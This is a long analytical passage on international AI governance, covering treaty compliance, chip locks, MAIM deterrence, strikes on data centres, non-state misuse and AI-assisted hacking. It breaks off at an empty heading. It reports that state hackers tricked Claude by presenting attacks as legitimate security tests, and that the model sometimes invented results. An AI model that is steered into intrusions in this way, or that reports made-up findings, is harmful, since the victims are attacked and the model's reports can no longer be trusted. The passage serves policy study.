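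George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply because they sign shallow treaties, which require little more than they would have done anyway. A deep treaty requires states to change their behaviour a lot, which usually gives each more to gain from cheating. In the deterrence condition p × f > g, when the gain from cheating (g) rises, the chance of getting caught (p) or the penalty (f) has to rise as well.

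The MIRI draft is about as deep as a treaty can be, since it would halt the most valuable work of some of the world's richest companies. Even so, many breaches would be of the kind that Chayes and Chayes describe. A university with three eight-chip servers in one building would be over the limit, perhaps without realising it. A poor country might have no officials who could trace chips. Researchers would keep arguing about which training methods "significantly increase" a model's capabilities. In these cases, an office that answers questions would help more than sanctions.

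The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. Neither vague wording nor a lack of capacity can explain that breach, and the treaty had no inspections. The START treaty of 1991 did have inspections. It required large cuts, with the United States and the Soviet Union each phasing out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads, and it was fairly successful. But a few hidden warheads would have made little difference when each side was allowed to keep thousands. An AI treaty might have no such margin for cheating if one secret project could succeed.

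Finke assumes what he calls the more pessimistic case, in which the great powers would face only minor material penalties for breaking an AI agreement and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If he is right about the penalties, the argument of Downs and his colleagues implies that a deep treaty would last only while leaders were too frightened of superintelligence to want to cheat. Reputation is also worth most to a country that expects to keep trading with the others, and Finke is unsure whether countries with advanced AI would still gain from trade with countries without it.

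### Chips that need both governments' permission

A more hopeful possibility is for the signatories to control each other's AI hardware. Scher and colleagues describe a licensing system in which new chips would contain locks and need approval from several governments to keep working.

In a simple version, each chip would store an American and a Chinese verification key and a licence expiry date. To renew the licence, each government would use its secret key to sign a short message containing the chip's serial number and a new expiry date. The chip would check both signatures and shut down if either was missing. A government could then enforce the treaty by not signing a renewal, which is much easier than organising sanctions or bombing a data centre. Another option is a kill switch that would let each country permanently disable the other's clusters.

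The licences would have to expire very quickly. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of its top speed would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. With a 30-day licence, a government that broke the treaty just after a renewal could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP before the chips stopped. Hourly licences would prevent this, but then every hospital and bank using AI would depend on Washington and Beijing to approve its chips every hour, and a network failure might look exactly like an attack.

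The technology is also not ready. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that it would take two to five years to develop locks able to resist a capable state that feared getting caught. Fitting them to existing chips might take another year or two. A state that no longer cared about getting caught could try to break the locks, and a country with its own chip factories could secretly make chips without them.

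Mutual locks would also give each government strong leverage in unrelated disputes. The United States could threaten to switch off Chinese data centres over Taiwan, and China could threaten to switch off American ones over tariffs. Fear of retaliation might deter both. But a country would have to be very worried about superintelligence before it accepted that kind of dependence.

### What each side would give up

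Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would cede America's technological lead. That may overstate the loss to America. A ban on large new training runs might preserve the lead for some time, because companies could keep running their existing models, and the best of those are American.

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to restrict trade. Such a threat might get China to negotiate, but it would also hurt American businesses, and a government that signs under pressure has more reason to cheat later. An article in Lawfare suggests a gentler approach, in which the two countries would cooperate so that both obtain transformative AI at around the same time, preserving the balance of power. It argues that a truce makes more sense the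 closer the race is. Under this approach, the United States would have to give up an advantage that it now spends a great deal to keep.

Inspections could also leak secrets. The MIRI draft would bar inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training site and would allow less intrusive checks at military facilities. However, a developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to disclose all its training code and data, and the technical body would have to pass everything it received to both the American and Chinese governments. A French company might reasonably see this as letting two foreign governments read its work. Monitored runs could use only methods from an approved list, which would limit the harm, and the draft could reduce it further by letting the technical body withhold anything the two governments did not need for checking compliance.

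The danger of helping authoritarian governments is harder to remove. The treaty would give every member a reason to gather AI hardware in a few places and keep lists of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a successful race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a serious point if superintelligence is close, but the treaty could still harm a Chinese engineer whose government uses it as an excuse to watch her. The draft forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and promises them asylum, but they would have to leave their country to receive it.

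### Leaving the treaty

Under the MIRI draft, a country could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that year, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it would still face sabotage or attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

Finke recommends only four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to match the leaders. The members would need time to respond before that country finished its data centre, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Roughly seven in ten of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements are longer than this.

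The two proposals differ because they guard against different dangers. A long notice period gives the remaining members more time to deal with a country that is leaving, while a short one makes it safer to join, since a member that gets into trouble can get out. To reduce the need to leave, Finke also recommends that the agreement run for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions under which development could safely resume. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed contained specific criteria for ending the whole agreement.

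A notice period for withdrawal works only if the departing government chooses to respect it. North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT remains disputed, and the sanctions that followed did not stop its nuclear programme. A great power that expelled inspectors while its data centres were intact could exceed the MIRI limit the same day. Unless the chips had working locks, the other members would have to decide very quickly whether to let the training run finish.

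## The view that the threat of sabotage or force must stand behind any limit

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that rival states would let such a training run finish. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper was published. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that its rivals know this. A state that gets close therefore risks sabotage, and if it expects this, it has a reason to hold back even though no court could order it to.

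### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself. Under MAIM, however, a country acts before its rival's AI is ready instead of striking back after an attack.

The threat escalates in steps. States start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities against assets unrelated to AI. The early steps give the target a chance to back down.

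Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states would have to maintain this arrangement deliberately. They want governments to explain their escalation ladders in advance, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals check what the centres are doing. They also want AI projects to stay vulnerable, on the model of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other's missiles.

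MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed using force in a 2023 TIME article. He wanted an international moratorium on frontier AI development, and wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement broke it. The MIRI draft treaty keeps a version of this as its last resort.

Yudkowsky's strike would enforce a rule that many countries agreed on, while MAIM needs no treaty because each state acts to protect itself. The two approaches also require different amounts of damage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mainly want to stop one country from getting far ahead, so a delay that lets the others catch up may be enough. Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it, so for him a delay helps only if people use the time to solve the problem or can keep delaying it again.

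A threat of sabotage or force works only if rivals can see dangerous progress and recognise the forbidden step. The attack must do lasting damage, and the attacker must be able to bear the retaliation. A state must also believe that holding back will leave it better off.

### Recognising the forbidden step

Hendrycks's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs develop the next generation of AI without human researchers. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that this would be much harder to recognize than a nuclear launch. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they warn of "salami slicing", where a country advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. This already looks like a problem. Amodei's remark that AI is speeding up AI development describes a gradual change, and it would be hard to name the day when human researchers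 stopped mattering.

Nuclear arms inspectors have been able to use physical evidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Governments do not yet have an instrument that can detect whether a rival's AI model is about to become dangerous.

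Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Vagueness can make people cautious. But anyone planning to attack a power grid knows it is a hostile act, while an AI company's engineers can cross a vague line just by doing their ordinary jobs slightly better, perhaps without noticing.

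Even a clear line is useless if rivals can't see who has crossed it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that watching chips and data centres would miss advances in algorithms. He points to DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. He also worries about false alarms. For example, China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and Washington might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and attack. If each government fears the other is about to make this mistake, both have a reason to strike early.

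Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these dangers but attribute them to the race. They argue that states would spy on each other and misread the evidence even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would at least reduce the confusion. This is a fair defence of their recommendations, but it gives much less support to the prediction that the threat will keep the peace.

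Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that the threat of attack gives a state the leverage to demand inspections. This too is doubtful. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls the argument circular, because the threat depends on a red line that nobody can monitor until the inspections begin.

Experts also disagree about how much warning there would be. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks a recursion could take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it takes months or years. A few months would be enough time for an attack if spies noticed the recursion near its start, but not if they spent most of that time arguing over what they had found.

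### Why sabotage alone may not deter

Suppose a government values winning the race at V and its project costs c. Rivals stop the project with probability q. Holding back brings in R, perhaps through shared benefits. If rivals also punish a project they have stopped, by attacking other things the government cares about, it loses a further F. Nobody could easily punish a state that had won, so F applies only when the sabotage works. The government does better by holding back when

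R > (1 − q) × V − q × F − c,

which means that q must be above (V − c − R) / (V + F).

With invented values of 100 for V and 10 for c, this gives:

| What rivals offer or threaten besides sabotage | Chance of successful sabotage needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% |
| A reward of 30 for holding back | 60% |
| A punishment of 50 for a project they stop | 60% |
| Both | 40% |

If sabotage is the only threat, a government loses little by trying to build superintelligence, because it ends up without it whether it stops voluntarily or rivals stop it. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND made this objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025).

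MIRI doubts that sabotage can come near 90%. Developers watch training runs closely and can return to the last saved version if somebody corrupts one. An attack that destroys chips has to reach many different machines in many places, and operators can switch off the power once they notice it. In the war games that MIRI's analyst describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, which slowed their AI development but didn't stop it. MIRI concludes that the threat would have to include wider punishment, which makes an uncontrolled war more likely.

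Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even when it doesn't stop a determined rival, because the rival has to spend money and time protecting its project, and everyone else can infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. They hope to delay a dangerous race for some years until states can build a more stable system. Delay is more plausible than complete deterrence. A leader seven months ahead would lose its whole advantage if attacks delayed it by seven months and the follower didn't suffer similar attacks.

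The table also suggests rewarding restraint as an alternative to punishment. A reward can lower the threshold as much as a threat of wider attacks, with far less risk of war. The economist Thomas Schelling, an early theorist of deterrence, pointed out that a threat must come with a promise, because a person who expects to be shot anyway has no reason to stop walking. In AI the promise is hard to believe, because a country that pauses can't be sure its rival has no hidden project. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war.

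Resilience to attack conflicts with MAIM. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make America's AI industry harder to disrupt, so that nobody gains much by attacking it. Hendrycks and Khoja would see heavy protection of a frontier project as a possible bid for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors MAIM over an all-out race but warns of a dangerous situation in between, in which projects can resist cyberattacks but not missiles. A government could then stop a project only with a missile strike or something more drastic.

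### Who would dare to attack?

Wildeford and Delaney think China might decide that American domination was a smaller risk than nuclear war. They note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack, and that a missile strike on a data centre in Texas would be more provocative. They also point out that governments see training AI as normal and bombing data centres as outrageous, and that this would have to change before anyone believed a threat to bomb one.

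Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM "doesn’t depend on retaliation", since the attacker moves first. It doesn't depend on attribution either, because a project that fears sabotage may slow down without knowing who would carry it out. But this leaves open how the victim would respond. An anonymous attack may reduce the danger of retaliation, though the victim would have a short list of suspects.

They expect norms to change as officials understand what superintelligence could do. That may happen, but history suggests that nuclear weapons would still make leaders hesitate to attack. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, but attacked neither. Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their programmes were attacked.

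### What international law permits

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat of force as well as its use. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that threatening force is unlawful if using that force would be. A government that publicly threatened to bomb a foreign data centre could therefore break the law even if it never attacked.

The UN Charter's ban on force has two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto it. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many states accept that this covers an imminent attack. The traditional test comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, insisted that the need for self-defence must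 be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

A training run that might produce a weapon next year doesn't meet that test. Some governments read imminence more broadly and ask whether they are about to lose their last chance to act. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can itself be considered an act of war. If most states accepted that, almost any large military research programme could justify an attack.

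A government has lawful responses short of force. It can refuse to sell chips, because it normally has no duty to sell them. It can also take countermeasures, which means temporarily breaking its own obligations to a state that has wronged it, to make that state comply. A countermeasure must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, and the injured state must normally demand compliance first. Suspending part of a trade agreement could qualify. A cyber operation that briefly disabled a data centre might also qualify, but many lawyers would treat one that wrecked the machines as force, which countermeasures may never involve.

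A countermeasure must also respond to an earlier breach of international law. No general rule of international law bans training a very capable model, so this option would hardly be available without a treaty. People who favour threats therefore have good reason to want a treaty as well.

Different rules apply once states are at war, though they don't make it legal to start one. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If in doubt, attackers must treat it as civilian. A centre that trains military AI could qualify even if banks also use it, but the expected harm to civilians may still make the attack unlawful.

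### Attacks on nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. Israel claimed self-defence, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Supporters credit it with delaying an Iraqi bomb by years. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that the raid prompted Iraq to begin a serious, secret weapons programme. That programme employed thousands of people and enriched uranium by methods that didn't need a reactor. Iraq never got a bomb, in large part because of the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed.

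Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin until they broke. MIRI says it probably affected about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. Internal American estimates, reported by the New York Times in 2012, were that it delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, but outside analysts doubted this because Iran kept producing enriched uranium. Iran replaced the broken machines within months and built up its own hacking forces.

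In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed it by only a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Eight months after the strikes, the United States went to war with Iran again, partly to stop it from getting a nuclear weapon.

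The physical damage has lasted. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council in October 2026 that his inspectors had seen no attempt to repair the sites, according to PTI's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). But since the 2025 bombing the agency has been unable to check on the 440.9 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported experts' warnings that Iran might still have enough for up to ten bombs after further processing.

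The strikes also made Iran's nuclear programme harder to monitor. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. As of November 2026 Iran had still not let them in, and the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American action against Iran as a model for MAIM. The case shows that a powerful attacker can wreck large facilities but may afterwards be unable to track what matters most.

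### Copies, chips and dispersed data centres

A trained model is even easier to save than Iran's uranium. Its developer can copy the weights to another country before an attack, and the researchers will still know how they trained it. Chips are a better target, especially if export controls prevent the country from buying more. Destroying them delays the next model, though the existing one can still run on any computers that remain.

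Recent wars provide some evidence about the damage. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones attacked Amazon data centres in the Gulf, the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial ones, according to UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026). Cloud companies divide their data centres into separate zones so that the others keep running if one fails. The strikes badly impaired two of Amazon's three zones in the United Arab Emirates at once, according to Abuwasel's *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (2026). Services there were still disrupted 11 days later.

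Within a week in October, Ukrainian drones struck three of the six Russian data centres belonging to Yandex, the country's leading internet company. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, reported that one of them housed two of the company's three supercomputers for training AI. Yandex moved work to other sites after the first strike, but Ukraine then hit two of those. Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026) reported that after the second attack the company could not say when its equipment would be running again.

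These attacks weaken the claim that dispersal makes AI safe from sabotage. Ordinary cloud services can move to any spare servers, but few sites have enough AI chips to take over a large training run. But Ukraine was already at war with Russia and had much less to fear from escalation than China would if it attacked the United States. Developers may also learn to train frontier models across many small sites, which would make it much harder to destroy enough chips.

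All this favours acting early, while a rival is still building data centres and before it has a dangerous model to copy. MIRI accordingly recommends red lines around chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to detect than recursive self-improvement. But an early attack is harder to justify as self-defence, because the danger is further away and less certain. By the time a threat is imminent enough to satisfy the *Caroline* test, copies of the model's weights may be in many places.

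### Large state projects and small hidden groups

A large state project is in many ways the best target for threats of sabotage or force. Rivals can watch and attack its data centres. Its leaders also stand to lose their country, and they can negotiate over what would end the threats.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect MAIM to restrain terrorists or other rogue actors. They say that MAIM, like nuclear deterrence, requires keeping destabilising capabilities from anyone who isn't a rational actor. For these groups, they rely instead on denying access to dangerous AI.

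Threats work badly on small groups, which have little to lose and are hard to find. Some of their members may welcome a fight. If an intelligence agency finds a group, the local police can usually do more than a missile strike could. The United States and some of its allies claim a right to strike groups in countries that are unwilling or unable to stop them. This claim is disputed, and it rests on an actual or imminent armed attack, which altering a model is not. Bombing a flat where a gang runs an open-weight model on one server would probably kill the neighbours, and anyone else could still download the same model.

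## The view that defences matter most, because some groups will never comply

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and gangs by tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of capable models and building in safeguards against misuse. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, doubts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that this can work for more than a couple of years. She thinks governments should assume that dangerous abilities will spread, and use the time before they do to prepare.

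Her main reason is that matching a given level of ability is getting cheaper, which also weakens limits on training compute. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained models with more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

A rule for frontier models applies to a few companies with enormous data centres. But a rule against any model that could help a novice attack a power grid would apply to more people each year, and eventually to anyone with a good gaming computer. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everybody who owned a large plot of land. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, real nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

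Toner calls the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She supports modest delays in releasing models openly, because the delays lengthen this buffer. She also wants developers to test for dangerous abilities early, so that defenders know what to prepare for. When she presses people who call for non-proliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two, so her position is closer to theirs than it sounds.

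### Three ways to reduce the harm

Bernardi and colleagues sort defensive measures by when they take effect. Some make an attack harder to attempt, some make it likelier to fail, and others limit the damage if it succeeds. If N is the number of attempts, a the chance that each succeeds and D the damage from a success, the expected harm is

N × a × D.

Suppose 40 gangs a year attack hospitals, a quarter of them succeed and each success costs €10 million. The expected harm is €100 million a year. Halving the number of gangs that attack, their success rate and the cost of each success would reduce it to €12.5 million, without anyone having to identify the gang members.

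The defensive work usually falls to hospitals, water companies, banks and firms that make DNA to order, all of which a government can regulate at home. Supporters of this view could make more of that advantage. For example, a government can require a DNA company to screen its customers even if it has no idea where a dangerous customer lives.

### What Aum Shinrikyo managed to do

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a rich group outside government that tried to kill very large numbers of people. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia. Some estimates put its assets near $1 billion, though others are much lower. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had recruited science graduates and set several of them to work on weapons.

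Their biological programme failed. From 1990 they tried to produce botulinum toxin and later anthrax, and they released the results several times in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. Their chemical programme produced sarin, a nerve agent, which killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. On 20 March 1995 five members released sarin on the Tokyo subway. At least 13 people died and thousands went to hospital. The toll could have been far higher, but the sect had made that batch in a hurry because it expected a police raid.

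Asahara and his followers were within reach of Japanese law, but the threat of the death penalty did not deter them. Aum was a registered religious organisation, and Japan had capable police. Months before the subway attack, investigators had found chemical traces of sarin near one of Aum's compounds, but they moved slowly, partly because they were wary of interfering with a religion. Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018.

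Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the group for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and stressed how much its weapons work had depended on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing a job and rarely write down. If Tokyo escaped anthrax because the group lacked this skill, it matters a great deal whether AI can supply it.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used does not cause disease. Half of the participants could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI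 with the safety filters switched off.

The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

This result is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

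The participants also had only eight weeks, whereas Aum had years and trained scientists, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask it better questions. But the organisers provided a working laboratory and supplies, which a real group would have to obtain without attracting attention.

Models have improved a lot since then. The newest model that most of the trial's participants could have used for long was OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. In June 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so anyone can now download a stronger model than the participants had. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison.

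### The Khan network

A group that lacks skill can sometimes buy the results of a state's work. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied designs for uranium centrifuges while working for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s. He used them for Pakistan's nuclear programme, then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His associates ran front companies in Dubai and ordered parts from workshops in several countries. A Malaysian factory that made thousands of components said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry.

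The network lasted for more than 15 years. In October 2003 American and British intelligence tracked a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, on its way to Libya. The German government asked the owner to divert it to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts on board. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him.

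Other governments broke up the network without getting custody of the man who ran it, because his customers needed heavy equipment that had to be shipped by sea. A network selling stolen model weights would have no heavy equipment to ship.

### Resolution 1540 and the Proliferation Security Initiative

In April 2004, partly in response to Khan, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every state to ban non-state groups from making, buying or moving nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to punish anyone who helps them. States must also secure dangerous materials and control their borders and exports. Unlike a treaty, the resolution binds all UN members whether or not they agreed to it.

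Resolution 1540 deals with the enforcement asymmetry by making each government responsible for its own territory, but it has no inspectors and no set penalties. A committee collects reports and puts states that need help in touch with states that offer it. This helps governments that want to comply but lack the money. It does much less about governments that pass the law and then ignore it.

The resolution already applies to some uses of AI. Someone who knowingly used a model to help a sect design a pathogen would be giving the kind of assistance it describes. But it does not cover cyberattacks, or publishing a model that a sect might later misuse.

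The Proliferation Security Initiative, which President George W. Bush announced in May 2003, aims to stop weapons shipments. Five months earlier, Spanish forces had boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen but had to let it go because no law prohibited the delivery. More than 100 governments, though not China, have since endorsed the initiative and promised to search suspicious cargoes where national and international law already allow it.

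On the high seas, a ship is normally under the authority of the country whose flag it flies. The United States has therefore signed agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries where many ships are registered to speed up permission to board. Under some of these agreements, a few hours without a reply counts as consent. Governments could copy this arrangement to catch smuggled AI chips, but it would not stop a group from downloading an AI model.

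### How a state can shelter a gang

Ransomware gangs break into computers, lock or steal the data, and demand payment. Many of their leaders live in Russia, whose constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. Some of their malware switches itself off on computers set to Russian, which spares the gangs trouble with the local police.

In December 2019, American prosecutors charged Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of a gang called Evil Corp, and the government offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest. The Treasury Department said he had also worked for the FSB, Russia's security service. British police published photographs of his customised Lamborghini. The American and British authorities had plenty of evidence about who he was, but they could not reach him in Moscow.

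Russia can act against ransomware gangs on its territory when its leaders want to. In January 2022 the FSB detained 14 suspected members of one gang, REvil, and said it had acted at the request of the United States. Cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. A government has some reason to leave gangs alone if they provide it with useful hackers and embarrass its rivals.

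Other countries have done better by disrupting the ransomware business. In February 2024 police from ten countries took over the servers of LockBit, then the most active ransomware group. Its alleged leader stayed in Russia after his indictment, but Israel arrested one of the group's developers and sent him to the United States. The research firm Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments fell by about 35% that year and attributed the fall partly to victims who refused to pay. A hospital with good backups can refuse to pay, so the fall in payments is some of the best evidence for the defensive view.

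### Spies and criminals with AI

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000. In November, Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a small number of them. The hackers told Claude it was helping with legitimate security tests. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, although the model sometimes invented results.

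In February 2026, Amazon similarly found that a Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. He relied on exposed login pages and weak passwords. When he met a well-defended network, he usually gave up and looked for an easier one.

That is encouraging for defenders, but Anthropic could see the attacks on its list only because the hackers used its servers. A gang that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no supplier that could notice its attacks or close its account. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects such gangs to manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that private use of AI also hides work on weapons of mass destruction, so governance based on nuclear-style inspections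 is no longer enough.

### How long is the buffer?

At hacking, open-weight models are roughly half a year behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. The open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released less than seven months before it, for about half the price. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real company should be harder to attack.

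Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, but the gap depends on the test. On one benchmark, GLM-5.3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed in general ability by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to train for.

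Z.ai itself thought GLM-5.3 was dangerous enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. It then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Two weeks is useful for fixing the model's own safeguards, but it gives everyone else very little time to repair their software.

Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself during the OpenAI hack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same article quotes a critic, Papadatos, who points out that a hospital, unlike a ransomware crew, cannot change its tactics in a week.

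### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to use the buffer in the way Toner recommends. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at hacking, so Anthropic withheld it from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and open-source developers access so they could look for flaws in their own software.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported a critical count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. By 2 November Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings from the model. Its public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that findings had increased by almost 12,000 since September, but fixes by only 15.

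That is a poor result, though the ledger omits much of the work. It covers only open-source software (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026), so repairs that Microsoft or Cisco make to their own products do not appear. Anthropic said in a project update that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had contained over five times as many patches as usual. Fixes also take time to appear in the ledger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later tally of 629 confirmed patches among 5,087 open-source flaws. That is about 12%, compared with roughly 4% in Garrity's count, but most of the flaws still have no confirmed fix.

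The bottleneck is having enough people to check reports of software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said in October that the company's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. The new service sends findings to maintainers who ask for them, so the checking falls to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

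### When a patch helps the attacker

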